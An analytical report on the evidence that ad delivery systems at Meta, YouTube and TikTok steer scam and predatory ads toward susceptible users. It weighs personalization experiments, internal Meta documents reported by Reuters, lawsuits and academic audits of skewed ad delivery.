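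Even if the second explanation is correct, the system could still be steering scam ads toward vulnerable users, because the habitual clickers it sends them to may also be easier to defraud. Finding that scam ads and honest ads reach the same audience would show that the system doesn't treat scams differently, but that audience could still be more vulnerable than average.

Good evidence shows that some people see more ads of every kind. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that ads made up 12.8% of the items in the average participant's Facebook feed, but the share varied widely (standard deviation 4.6 percentage points). About two-thirds of the daily variation came from lasting differences between users. Of the characteristics tested, age best predicted these differences, but it explained only about 1% of them.

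These differences can make raw counts of scam ads misleading. Someone who scrolls through 800 items a day, 17% of them ads, sees 136 ads, while someone who scrolls through 200 items, 8% of them ads, sees 16. If 3% of ads are scams for both, the first person sees about four scam ads a day and the second sees about one every two days. From the counts alone, the platform would seem to have singled out the first person. Still, the first person does see more scam ads, which matters if heavy users are also more susceptible.

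The cheap-slot explanation assumes that scammers can't afford to bid much. This may be true of someone selling a useless supplement, but in the leaked records that Qurium analyzed, each registration for a fake investment was worth about $71 to the affiliate. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also cite research suggesting that older users are more valuable to advertisers, which should make their slots more expensive. Scammers looking for cheap slots would then reach younger audiences, so a skew toward older people would count against the explanation.

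Several of these explanations could be true at once. A study that rules out only the advertiser's choice of audience shows that delivery affects who sees the ads, but not that users' susceptibility is the reason.

### Experiments that removed personalization or ads

Defenders of personalization can argue that it protects most people from scam ads. When people hide or ignore certain ads, the system shows them fewer ads of that kind. Honest advertisers will also pay more to reach likely buyers, which makes it harder for scammers to win the auction. If this is right, turning personalization off should expose the average user to more scams.

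Some studies suggest that personalized ads suit people better than random ones. In the browser-extension experiment, people clicked much less on ads that Facebook had picked for someone else. But by that standard, a click on a fake investment ad also counts as a good match, and the study did not measure scam ads. It also recruited its participants through Facebook ads, so they may respond to ads more than most people.

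According to slides discussing Alessandro Acquisti's *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, a study with 493 participants and 2,370 products found that targeted ads left consumers better off than randomly chosen products would have, but worse off than an online search. Prices in the ads were on average 25% higher than in search results, and the ads were more likely to come from vendors with an F rating. People found the targeted ads more relevant mainly when they had already searched for the product.

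As part of a nine-year experiment, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary Facebook users with a random group who saw no ads in their news feeds. Among 53,083 users, the two groups placed about the same value on Facebook. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta. The result suggests that ads do little harm to the typical user, but a few people could lose a lot without changing the average much. If one user in 1,000 lost $1,000 to a scam ad, the average loss would be $1.

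In the most direct test, *More and Scammier Ads*, Mai, Coelho and colleagues (2025) created YouTube accounts for a fictional 34-year-old man and had software watch videos with them in Australia, Canada, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The software played the same sequences of 400 videos at the same time on accounts with different privacy settings. Annotators who did not know the accounts' privacy settings labeled the ads that played before the videos. They counted an ad as predatory if it tried to manipulate people into a bad deal by deceiving them or hiding information, which includes predatory loans as well as scams.

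Turning personalization off raised the predatory share of ads from 2.5% to 8.7%. The accounts also saw 30% more ads overall. The effect varied greatly with the type of video.

| Type of video | Predatory share, default settings | Predatory share, personalization off |
|---|---|---|
| Children's | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Popular | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Science | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| News | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Conspiracy | 5.5% | 25.3% |

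The increase from the middle column to the last supports the platforms' argument. Mai and colleagues suggest that without personal data, a user is worth less to honest advertisers, so scammers can win the slot with a low bid. The predatory share rose about as much when the accounts left personalization on but stopped YouTube from using their activity history. But in a smaller test with a female persona, withholding the history alone made little difference. The increase was not statistically significant in Canada or for children's videos.

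The differences within the last column suggest that delivery systems do play a part. YouTube's explanations for these ads listed only the time of day and the viewer's general location, which suggests that advertisers had not chosen to appear on conspiracy videos. Yet the share of predatory ads was 18 times as high on those videos as on children's videos. The researchers suspect that YouTube's delivery system used data about each video's usual audience, even when it couldn't use data about the individual viewer. If so, personalization can protect the average user while delivery still concentrates predatory ads on certain audiences.

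The experiment can't show what personalization does to the people most at risk, because the accounts never clicked on an ad and so looked to YouTube like people with no interest in scams. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that users interested in predatory ads might see fewer of them after turning personalization off. To test this, researchers would need to take accounts with a history of clicking on scam ads and turn personalization off for a random half of them.

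## The view that companies know of the steering and tolerate it

Steering could begin as an accident, but it would stop being one if the company learned of it, could prevent it and chose not to. Critics of Meta believe this has happened and therefore reject the word "unintended". Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, quotes the state's attorney general, Peter Neronha, who accused the company of having "knowingly exposed vulnerable users to fraud and scams".

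Most of the evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November and December 2025, in reports reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes. Meta employees in finance, lobbying, engineering and safety wrote the documents over about four years. Most of the documents concern how much fraud Meta allows, and only a few concern who sees it. They don't show what Google or TikTok knew.

### Bans, strikes and "low severity"

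Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud. An advertiser rated at 90% can therefore keep running ads, though Meta charges it more to win auctions.

Any such threshold implies a judgment about which mistake is worse. Let *p* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, *F* the harm from leaving a fraudster on the platform and *H* the harm from banning an honest business. A ban does more good than harm on average when:

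*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

At *p* = 95%, the two sides are equal if *H* is 19 times *F*, so the threshold makes sense only if banning one honest business is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. Suppose the system accurately rates 1,000 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudsters. Banning them all would stop 900 fraudsters and hurt 100 honest businesses, while under Meta's rule all 1,000 keep their accounts. The higher prices will drive some fraudsters away, which makes the rule less lenient than it looks. A mistaken ban can also ruin a small shop that finds most of its customers on Instagram. But 19 to one is close to the standard for a criminal conviction, and losing an advertising account is a much lighter punishment than prison.

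The ratio fits a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) quotes at length. The newspaper found that Meta had made scam enforcement a lower priority in recent years and put more weight on avoiding mistaken takedowns than on safety.

Meta also tolerated repeated violations. It blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, according to a 2024 document, and some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without losing access. Wrongly flagged ads could explain part of this gap. If the system wrongly flags one honest ad in 1,000, a retailer with 500,000 honest ads will collect 500 strikes. A fair rule would be based on strikes as a share of an account's ads, but the published figures don't show whether Meta used that measure.

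But size does not explain the case of Beijing Tengze Technology. In 2024 the company was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers, and Meta found that more than half of its ads broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company higher prices and kept it as a customer. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but gave no date. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said more generally that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

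In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, treating them as a bad user experience. Managers told staff to prioritize fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, since those scams could upset advertisers and public figures. Scams that used unknown brands were a lower priority, even when people lost their savings. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Those reports were about private messages, so they don't show how Meta handled complaints about ads. Stone acknowledged that Meta had laid off staff in this period but said it had since greatly increased the number of people working on scam ads.

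The 2022 label is out of date. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly listed fraud and scams among "high-severity violations", according to the County of Santa Clara. The same year, Meta gave scams the highest possible score in an internal ranking of legal, regulatory, reputational and financial risks to the company. That score does not show how much weight Meta gave to users' losses.

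### Revenue limits, expected fines and targets

In the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, according to a February 2025 document described by Reuters. This was about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," wrote the manager in charge, who noted that the allowance also had to cover honest ads blocked by mistake. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

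The allowance probably did restrain the team, but less than its size suggests. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those that falsely claim to represent a brand or public figure. If Meta lost all the revenue from each ad it blocked, the allowance would have let the team stop less than 4% of them. But when Meta blocks an ad, another advertiser takes the slot, so Meta loses only the difference in price. If the scammer would have paid $20 for a thousand views and the replacement pays $18, Meta loses $2, and the team can block ten times as many ads within the allowance.

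Another figure in the documents partly supports Stone's reply. In 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in $67 million a month, or about $400 million in half a year, which is three times the 0.15% allowance. Unless replacement ads replaced most of that revenue or a different team removed the campaigns, Meta was willing to exceed the allowance.

Meta's staff also compared likely fines with the income from scams. One document listed anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, about seven weeks' income from the ads with higher legal risk. In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Estimating fines is ordinary business planning and proves little by itself. According to the November document, however, Meta's leaders also decided to act only in response to impending regulation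 instead of volunteering to vet advertisers more closely, which is more damaging. Stone denied that this was company policy.

Waiting may no longer be to Meta's advantage. If the European Commission confirms its preliminary findings from December 2026, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

At a meeting in October 2024, Meta executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach to ads for scams and banned goods. Meta would avoid a rapid crackdown and focus on countries where it expected regulators to act soon. The executives then set a goal of gradually cutting the share of Meta's revenue from these ads to 5.8% by 2027.

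A company can have a legitimate reason to set a fraud target above zero. Banks, for example, accept some card fraud because stopping all of it would mean refusing too many honest customers. However, a bank often has to refund the victim, so it has a reason to weigh the victim's loss. A platform that bears none of the loss will tend to accept more fraud than is good for its users.

The targets are also weaker than they look because they are shares of a growing total. Meta could meet them by selling more honest ads, as the County of Santa Clara points out. The table shows how much money the targets would allow. The figures in its last two rows are based on the assumption that revenue keeps growing at 22%, the 2025 rate.

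| Year | Estimated or target share | Meta's revenue | Revenue from scams and banned goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.1% | $164.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 7.3% | $201 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | 6% | $246 billion (assumed) | $14.7 billion |
| 2027 | 5.8% | $300 billion (assumed) | $17.4 billion |

On these assumptions, Meta could meet every target and still earn more from such ads in 2027 than in 2024. Stone described the company's scam targets as "aggressive" and pointed to the fall in user reports. Some internal goals were stricter, including one to cut scam ads in certain markets by up to half.

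### The China episode

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can use them to advertise to people abroad. In 2024 this brought Meta more than $18 billion, over a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. The retailers Shein and Temu, which Meta did not consider a source of fraud, were together spending $17 million a day, roughly a third of the Chinese total. Banned ads made up more than a quarter of the remaining revenue.

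Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and the share of banned ads fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. A fall that size is worth about $1.8 billion a year at 2024 revenue. Late that year, managers asked the team to pause its work. One document said this was "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. By the middle of 2025, the share had risen back to about 16%.

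Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. He said Zuckerberg told the teams working on scams "to redouble efforts to reduce them all across the globe, including in China". Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg did, so the documents don't show who decided to close the team.

Scammers adapt, which might explain part of the rebound, and some of the fall to 9% might have faded even if the team had stayed. But adaptation does not explain why Meta shelved measures that worked or let new agencies in. Half of the advertising from newly verified agencies, which was running at $240 million a year, broke Meta's safety rules. Stone said Meta brought back the freeze in late 2024 because of this.

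In February 2025 managers dropped the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from other countries and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm" that came from China. Stone said the decision was meant to focus resources on the most serious risks to users worldwide. That is a reasonable principle, but Meta's own staff considered China the top "Scam Exporting Nation".

An exchange from May 2025 is more revealing because the employees gave their reason. Staff had found 800 Chinese accounts that produced $28 million of rule-breaking ads in one month. More than 75% of the spending came through accounts that had special protection because they belonged to Meta's partner agencies. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts that together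 brought in $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, and wanted to check first that colleagues responsible for ad growth did not object. Meta said that these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's business integrity operations, said the findings show a stark tension between revenue growth and consumer harm (Fortune, 2025). The episode is the best evidence that the amount of fraud on Meta is partly the company's choice, since Meta halved it within months and then let most of it return. It does not show whether the victims were more vulnerable than other users.

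### Cleaning up the Ad Library for Japan

In 2024, obvious scams on Facebook and Instagram upset Japanese officials, and Meta feared that Japan would make it check every advertiser's identity. Staff noticed that the officials were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. The staff called these searches a "simple test" of how well Meta was tackling scams, and they set out to do better on it.

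Meta's teams wrote that their aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". They first identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam ads in the library. They then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, with none on the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not introduce the identity checks.

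Stone said this was not misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platform, so a cleaner library means "fewer scam ads on the platform." The deletions were real and each one protected someone, but they also made the officials' searches an unreliable test of how many scam ads remained. Suppose that 10,000 scam ads are running in Japan and the officials' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the searches will find none, although 95% of the scam ads are still running.

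Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". The main evidence for that description is what Meta did next. It compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries and added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, which it used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. It also rechecked every ad that came up in a new search and made the library show only active ads by default, so that past scams no longer appeared. Rechecking ads that people search for is a sensible way to catch more scams, but outsiders who count scam ads in the library will then underestimate how many are running.

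The cleanup was far from complete. Stanciuc describes one ad from Rhode Island's case that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and appeared in the library in more than 2,000 versions.

### Four meanings of "unintended"

People who disagree about whether the steering is unintended often mean different things by the word. Someone at Meta may have designed the steering, foreseen it or knowingly left it in place, or the company may never have looked for it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

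| Claim about Meta | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| It designed the steering | A plan or instruction to send scam ads to susceptible people |
| It foresaw the steering | A forecast or warning that the delivery system would do so |
| It knowingly left the steering in place | A remedy that managers understood and turned down |
| It never looked for the steering | Risk assessments that do not examine who sees scam ads |

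None of the documents that Reuters described supports the claim that Meta designed its system to steer fraudulent ads toward vulnerable users. Meta deliberately built a system to find people who will respond to ads, which is different from building one to find victims. Its policy of charging suspected scammers more is also some evidence against the claim, because it makes their ads less likely to win auctions for any user.

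Some retellings have blurred this distinction. Slashdot's *Bombshell Report Exposes How Meta Relied On Scam Ad Profits* quotes Ars Technica, which wrote that Meta's platforms "targeted" scam ads "to users most likely to click on them". Reuters made the narrower claim that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *DLCA v Meta Complaint* (2025) goes further than either, alleging that Meta's algorithms direct each fraud to the people "most vulnerable to the particular scam". That is possible, but a click doesn't show that someone is vulnerable, since a curious or skeptical person may click and then leave.

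The line about clicks does show that someone at Meta foresaw part of the problem. Reuters paraphrases it and does not say who wrote it or when, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a warning to managers or a passing remark by an engineer.

There is stronger evidence that Meta foresaw a different shift in who sees scam ads, from users in one country to users in others. After Taiwan began requiring identity checks for advertisers, Meta's experiments showed that ads blocked there ran more often in other countries. Many fraudsters advertise in several countries at once. If a fraudster spends $1,000 a day evenly across five countries and one of them blocks the ads, spreading the same budget over the other four raises daily spending in each from $200 to $250, or by 25%. In March 2025 Meta staff wrote that revenue from the blocked ads had moved to the other countries and added, "This would go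 for harm as well."

Here the platform's delivery system chose new recipients for scam ads, and Meta knew it. This comes close to meeting the test for something knowingly left in place, though it is not steering in the strict sense, because the new recipients lived in countries with weaker rules and were not necessarily easier to fool. Staff concluded that only worldwide identity checks would stop the harm from moving. Meta planned to announce such checks in 2025, but its leaders changed their minds. Stone said that identity checks are "not a silver bullet" and that Meta has more effective tools. Staff also prepared notes on the problem for Zuckerberg, though Reuters could not determine whether he saw them.

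The evidence that Meta knowingly tolerated the amount of fraud on its platform is strong. Managers had estimates of the revenue from fraud, tools that had reduced it and, at least in May 2025, a stated financial reason for not using them. To argue that Meta also tolerated the steering of scam ads toward susceptible people, critics have to infer that managers who knowingly left scam ads running, on a platform that personalizes every ad, accepted that those ads would be personalized too. This inference is fair but limited. The manager who set a revenue limit may never have read an engineer's note about clicks, and may have believed that personalization keeps most people away from scams. Reuters does not describe managers considering and rejecting any proposal to keep scam ads away from likely victims.

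Court filings from 2026 have not filled this gap. The County of Santa Clara alleges that Zuckerberg, a few senior executives and board members receive a "Long-Range Plan" that gives the share of illicit ads shown to users and the revenue from them. It also alleges that Meta can let through more or fewer illicit ads to hit revenue targets, for example by changing the 95% threshold. If true, these claims would show that the company's leaders knew about the illicit ads and that Meta could use fraud to manage its earnings. But the county makes both claims "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet shown proof, and neither claim concerns who sees the ads.

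The county devotes part of its complaint to steering. In that part, it relies on Reuters's line about clicks, Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to the US Senate, and Meta's public posts about its advertising technology, which describe how the system works for all ads. Consumer groups filed a brief in August 2026 that, according to NCLC (2026), addresses Meta's knowledge of fraudulent ads and its revenue from them.

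Meta may instead never have checked whether its ad delivery steers scam ads toward vulnerable users. The European Commission lends this some support, having preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess the likelihood or severity of the risk from scam ads. That finding concerns the spread of scam ads in general, and Meta rejects it. The Commission also notes that Meta identified the risk in its first four annual risk reports and that the risk remained largely unchanged throughout, so the finding is not that Meta was wholly unaware of it.

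Meta could check whether its ad delivery steers scam ads toward vulnerable users by extending its audience comparisons for housing ads to scam ads. Reuters describes no such comparison, although one may exist in documents that it did not describe or never obtained. If Meta never made one, that could be an oversight or a way to avoid learning something awkward. To tell which, investigators would need to find out whether anyone at Meta proposed a comparison and how their managers replied.

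## Whether delivery skews scam ads when advertisers do not target

Outsiders cannot see who receives another advertiser's ads, so the researchers who made the first controlled measurements of delivery skew ran their own ads. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent about $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads, which people saw millions of times. Facebook had said there was "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed to discrimination.

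### One audience, different ads

An ad may reach 60% women because more women than men were online that day, or because rival advertisers were bidding less for them. To rule out these explanations, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues kept the audience fixed, changed one feature of the ad and compared who received each version. If two ads run under the same conditions and still reach different people, the difference must come from how the platform treats the ads.

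The eligible audience was the same each time, but ads about bodybuilding reached audiences that were over 80% men, and ads about cosmetics reached audiences that were over 90% women. For job ads aimed at getting clicks, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber work, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi company jobs.

Budget alone also affected who saw an ad. When the researchers ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience was more than 55% men for the lowest budget and less than 45% men for the highest, presumably because other advertisers compete harder for women. An ad can therefore reach an uneven audience even if the platform does not predict who will like it.

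In another experiment, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads to measurably different audiences. Viewers could not have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested. A picture of a trusted television doctor could therefore influence who sees a scam ad from the first hour. This weakens the objection that Meta might remove a scam ad before the system has enough responses to learn where to steer it.

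None of these ads was a scam. They led to real websites, and the researchers measured skew by gender and race, not by susceptibility.

### What 132 Facebook users saw

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, studied ads that other people had placed, including deceptive ones. They recruited Americans through Facebook ads and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 184 people who enrolled, 132 were active (they contributed at least 30 ads). Each took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022. A browser extension copied the ads in their Facebook feeds and Facebook's record of whom each advertiser had targeted.

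The researchers and two trained assistants sorted 32,587 of these ads by hand. To judge whether an ad was deceptive, they visited the page it linked to and looked up reviews of the advertiser. They checked one another's work on a shared sample, and their agreement scored 0.726, where 1 is perfect.

The study classed four kinds of ads as "problematic" because participants disliked them more than ordinary ads: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads that Facebook's rules seemed to prohibit, and ads on sensitive subjects such as loans, gambling and weight loss. About half of the problematic ads were on sensitive subjects, and only 542, or roughly 13%, were deceptive. The deceptive category is the study's closest match to scam ads, but it is broader because it includes misleading claims and predatory business practices.

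Deceptive ads were the most unevenly spread. Their Gini coefficient was 0.69, and that of neutral ads was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means everyone sees the same number of ads and a value close to 1 means one person sees them all. Thirty-six people received 80% of the views of deceptive ads, compared with 60 people for neutral ads.

Some of this unevenness is expected. Participants saw only about four deceptive ads each on average, so even if everyone had been equally likely to see them, a few people would have seen eight or more and a couple none. Heavy users also see more ads of every kind. Ads for jobs and health care, which also interest some people much more than others, had coefficients of 0.59 and 0.60. The 36 people may have been unusually susceptible, but the concentration alone doesn't show that they were.

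To remove the effect of heavy use, Ali and colleagues calculated what share of each person's ads fell into each category. They then used regression to compare groups while holding other characteristics constant. Among younger white men without a degree, 0.8% of ads were deceptive. For otherwise similar people born before 1980, the share was 1.1 percentage points higher, or more than double. The study's text gives the age gap for clickbait as 1.3 points, but its results table gives 1.7. The table is probably right, because it lists 1.3 for Black participants.

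### The test with default targeting

Advertisers could have caused this age gap by choosing older audiences. Ali and colleagues found that advertisers included older people in the audiences for deceptive ads more often than in those for neutral ads. Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* describes a 2025 ad in which a doctored video of Donald Trump promised every American $5,000. The advertiser limited it to people over 65 in more than 20 states. The ad cost at most $3,000 and reached an estimated audience of more than a million.

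Ali and colleagues therefore looked separately at ads with default targeting, which made up 21% of those in the study. Any of the roughly 267 million American adults on Facebook could have received these ads. For each participant, the researchers calculated the share of these untargeted ads in each category, such as deceptive or clickbait. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

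| Type of ad | Share among younger white men without a degree | Gap for people born before 1980 | Gap for Hispanic people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problematic ads | 19.1% | +7.7 (2 to 13) | +1.7 (−8 to 12) |
| Clickbait | 2.3% | +4.1 (2 to 6) | −2.1 (−6 to 2) |
| Financial | 13.3% | +3.4 (−1 to 8) | +2.7 (−5 to 11) |
| Deceptive | 1.4% | +1.1 (0 to 2) | +2.8 (1 to 5) |
| Potentially prohibited | 1.3% | −0.3 (−1 to 0) | −0.9 (−2 to 0) |
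| Other sensitive subjects | 0.9% | −0.5 (−1 to 0) | −0.8 (−2 to 0) |

The 7.7-point gap for older people is the study's most striking result, but more than half of it comes from clickbait and only about a seventh from deceptive ads. Of these two parts, only the clickbait gap is statistically significant.

There may still be a gap. The estimate with default targeting is 1.1 points, the same as for all ads, where it was significant, but this test uses only about a fifth as many ads. The data are compatible with older people seeing anywhere from no more deceptive ads than younger people to more than twice as many.

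The study's "older" group is also broad. It includes everyone who was at least about 42 when the study ended, yet it has only 44 active participants. The study cannot show whether Facebook sends more deceptive ads to people in their seventies, whom many critics have in mind.

Among ads with default targeting, deceptive ads made up 4.2% of those shown to Hispanic participants, three times the 1.4% for the comparison group. The difference is statistically significant, but only 16 active participants were Hispanic. The average participant contributed about 50 ads with default targeting, so the whole gap may come from around two dozen ads. The researchers also estimated 36 gaps for these ads without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The Hispanic result is stronger than the usual significance threshold requires, but across all ads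 the gap was only half a percentage point and not significant. Another study would need to confirm the Hispanic result.

Even a confirmed gap would not show that the system had found people who were easier to fool. If some of the deceptive ads were in Spanish, for example, Facebook would have shown them mainly to people who read Spanish.

Given the results of the budget experiment in *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali and colleagues go too far in attributing the gaps in this test purely to the platform's optimization. They did not know what the advertisers had spent, and an ad with a small budget may reach whoever is cheapest to reach. If older users cost more, as some research suggests, prices would steer ads away from them, and the true effect of prediction would be larger than it looks. The study also covers only Facebook's desktop site, and people who see scam ads mostly on a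 phone could have a very different experience.

The test gives good evidence that Facebook sent more clickbait to people over about 42 without advertisers asking it to. It gives only weak evidence of skew for scam ads, though that evidence is stronger for Hispanic users than for older ones.

### People who click on scam ads

Meta has much more data than any panel of volunteers. Its internal documents contain one statement about the delivery of actual scam ads, which is that people who click on them are likely to see more. The statement appears in the Reuters reporting reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes.

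This is the most direct evidence that delivery can steer scam ads. It comes from inside Meta, which had no reason to exaggerate, and it attributes the extra ads to the company's system. It also explains how 36 people in a panel of 132 could receive most of the deceptive ads, although Ali and colleagues did not track which ads each participant had clicked.

How much this matters depends on how many more scam ads are shown to people who click on them, which Reuters doesn't report. If 2% of users clicked on a scam ad and then saw three times as many scam ads as everyone else, they would receive about 6% of all scam ad views. If they saw ten times as many, they would receive 17%. In the first case, the system triples the risk for a small group, but most scam ad views still go to people who have never clicked on one.

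Reuters does not say whether Meta had run an experiment or whether an employee was describing how the system ought to behave. Simply comparing clickers with other users could mislead, because a man who reads about cryptocurrency every day may see many scam ads before he ever clicks on one, and would have kept seeing them even if he hadn't clicked. To isolate the effect of the click, Meta would have to compare him with someone who had the same history but didn't click.

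Meta's statement, as Reuters reports it, also covers only clicks. The scam advertisers whom Bloomberg interviewed in 2018 described a more dangerous process. In the passage quoted in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, Facebook tracks "who clicks on the ad and who buys the pills", then finds others who are likely to buy. If that is still right, the system learns from people who have already lost money.

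### Ads for colleges with poor results

Some of the best evidence about harmful ads comes from education. For-profit colleges in the United States have a record of leaving students with worse job prospects and more unpaid debt than comparable colleges, and critics accuse them of targeting Black Americans with their ads. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested whether Meta would show these colleges' ads disproportionately to Black users even when the advertiser did not target by race.

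They paired each of three for-profit colleges with a public one. All six accepted at least roughly half of their applicants and offered online degrees, so neither grades nor location should have affected who was interested. The two ads in each pair ran at the same time for 24 hours, with the same audience, a budget of $50 each and the goal of sending people to the college's website. In the first round, the wording was the same apart from the college's name, and the pictures showed a campus or a logo, with no faces.

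Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad, but not their race. Using North Carolina's voter records, which list race, the researchers built an audience of 15,000 Black voters from one set of regions and 15,000 white voters from another. A view around Raleigh could then only have come from a Black voter, and a view around Charlotte from a white one. They then swapped the regions and ran the ads again, in case location itself made a difference.

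The measure of skew is the Black share of the for-profit ad's viewers minus the Black share of the public college's viewers:

*D* = *s*(for-profit) − *s*(public)

If both ads reach an audience that is 60% Black, *D* is zero, and Meta has treated them alike. To check that a gap is larger than chance would produce, the researchers divided it by its standard error:

*Z* = *D* / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

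Here *s* is the Black share of the two ads' combined viewers, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people who saw each ad. A *Z* above 1.64 counts as significant. With 1,500 viewers per ad, about the smallest number in the study, an eight-point gap gives a *Z* of about 4.4.

In all six tests with neutral ads, the for-profit college reached the larger share of Black viewers, and the gap was significant in five. Copies of the colleges' real ads, which showed students' faces, widened the gaps. In one test of Strayer University against Colorado State University, the gap grew from 7 points to 11.

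Imana and colleagues then chose three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. Ads for all three had a larger share of Black viewers than ads for the public universities, and two of the gaps were significant. For DeVry University, 52% of viewers were Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State.

This is close to what critics of scam ads describe. The advertiser chose a balanced audience, and Meta sent the ad offering worse prospects to the group that had responded to such ads in the past. The comparison is imperfect because these universities grant real degrees and race is not a measure of how easily someone can be deceived.

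The effect may also be weaker for scams. The researchers chose colleges with active pages on Meta's platforms and large student bodies so that Meta would have plenty of data on who responded to them. Because the neutral ads looked almost identical, Meta probably relied on this history. A fraudster with a new account has no such history, so the system would have to rely on the ad's content and each user's past behavior, including any clicks on earlier scams.

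### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Outsiders usually study delivery systems by interacting with a platform in chosen ways and recording how it responds. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, explains that outsiders have little alternative because they cannot inspect the systems directly. Many researchers use automated accounts, as Mai and colleagues did on YouTube.

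For *From Scroll to Sale*, Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026) ran 56 such accounts on TikTok in March and April 2026. The accounts recorded about 80,000 videos, of which 30% were ads. Accounts that liked or shared videos received more ads, up to 37.6% of what they saw, while accounts that commented did not. Accounts also received more ads as they spent longer on the platform.

The researchers used the price of the phone as a stand-in for income. The most expensive phone received the fewest ads, and the cheapest received the largest discounts. But TikTok lets advertisers target people by device price, so these differences may come from targeting, delivery or both. The accounts' stated ages were 26 or 46, so the study did not cover people of retirement age, and it did not examine scams. The results do suggest that people who interact more with TikTok would see more scam ads even if scams were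 the same share of everyone's ads.

Researchers could test Meta's statement about clicks by setting up identical accounts and randomly assigning half to click on scam ads and half to click equally often on honest ads. They would then count the scam ads each group saw. Because the assignment was random, earlier interests could not explain a difference between the groups.

Such accounts often fail in practice. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned five of the study's accounts toward the end of the study and 15 more afterward. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. When they requested TikTok's data on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because the accounts had used the website instead of the app. If clicks on scam ads were similarly missing, researchers would wrongly conclude that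 clicking has no effect.

Researchers who use fake accounts also have to hide that the accounts are fake, or the platform may treat them differently. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses this work as an example of research that anti-fraud laws can obstruct. A fake account can imitate a gullible person's clicks, but it cannot be deceived and has no savings to lose.

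Other recent work counts deceptive ads without comparing the people who see them. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected ads from 450 news websites and found more than 10,000 cases in which an ad led to a promotional page disguised as an article. American visitors encountered 2.5 times as many different websites hosting such pages as European visitors did. Advertisers often choose which country to target, so this difference may not come from delivery optimization.

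A report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found tens of thousands of ads linked to Medicare scams on Meta's platforms, according to the Miami Herald. The ads received about 215 million views in a year. Most people on Medicare are over 65, so these ads would probably reach an older audience even if Meta's predictions had no effect.

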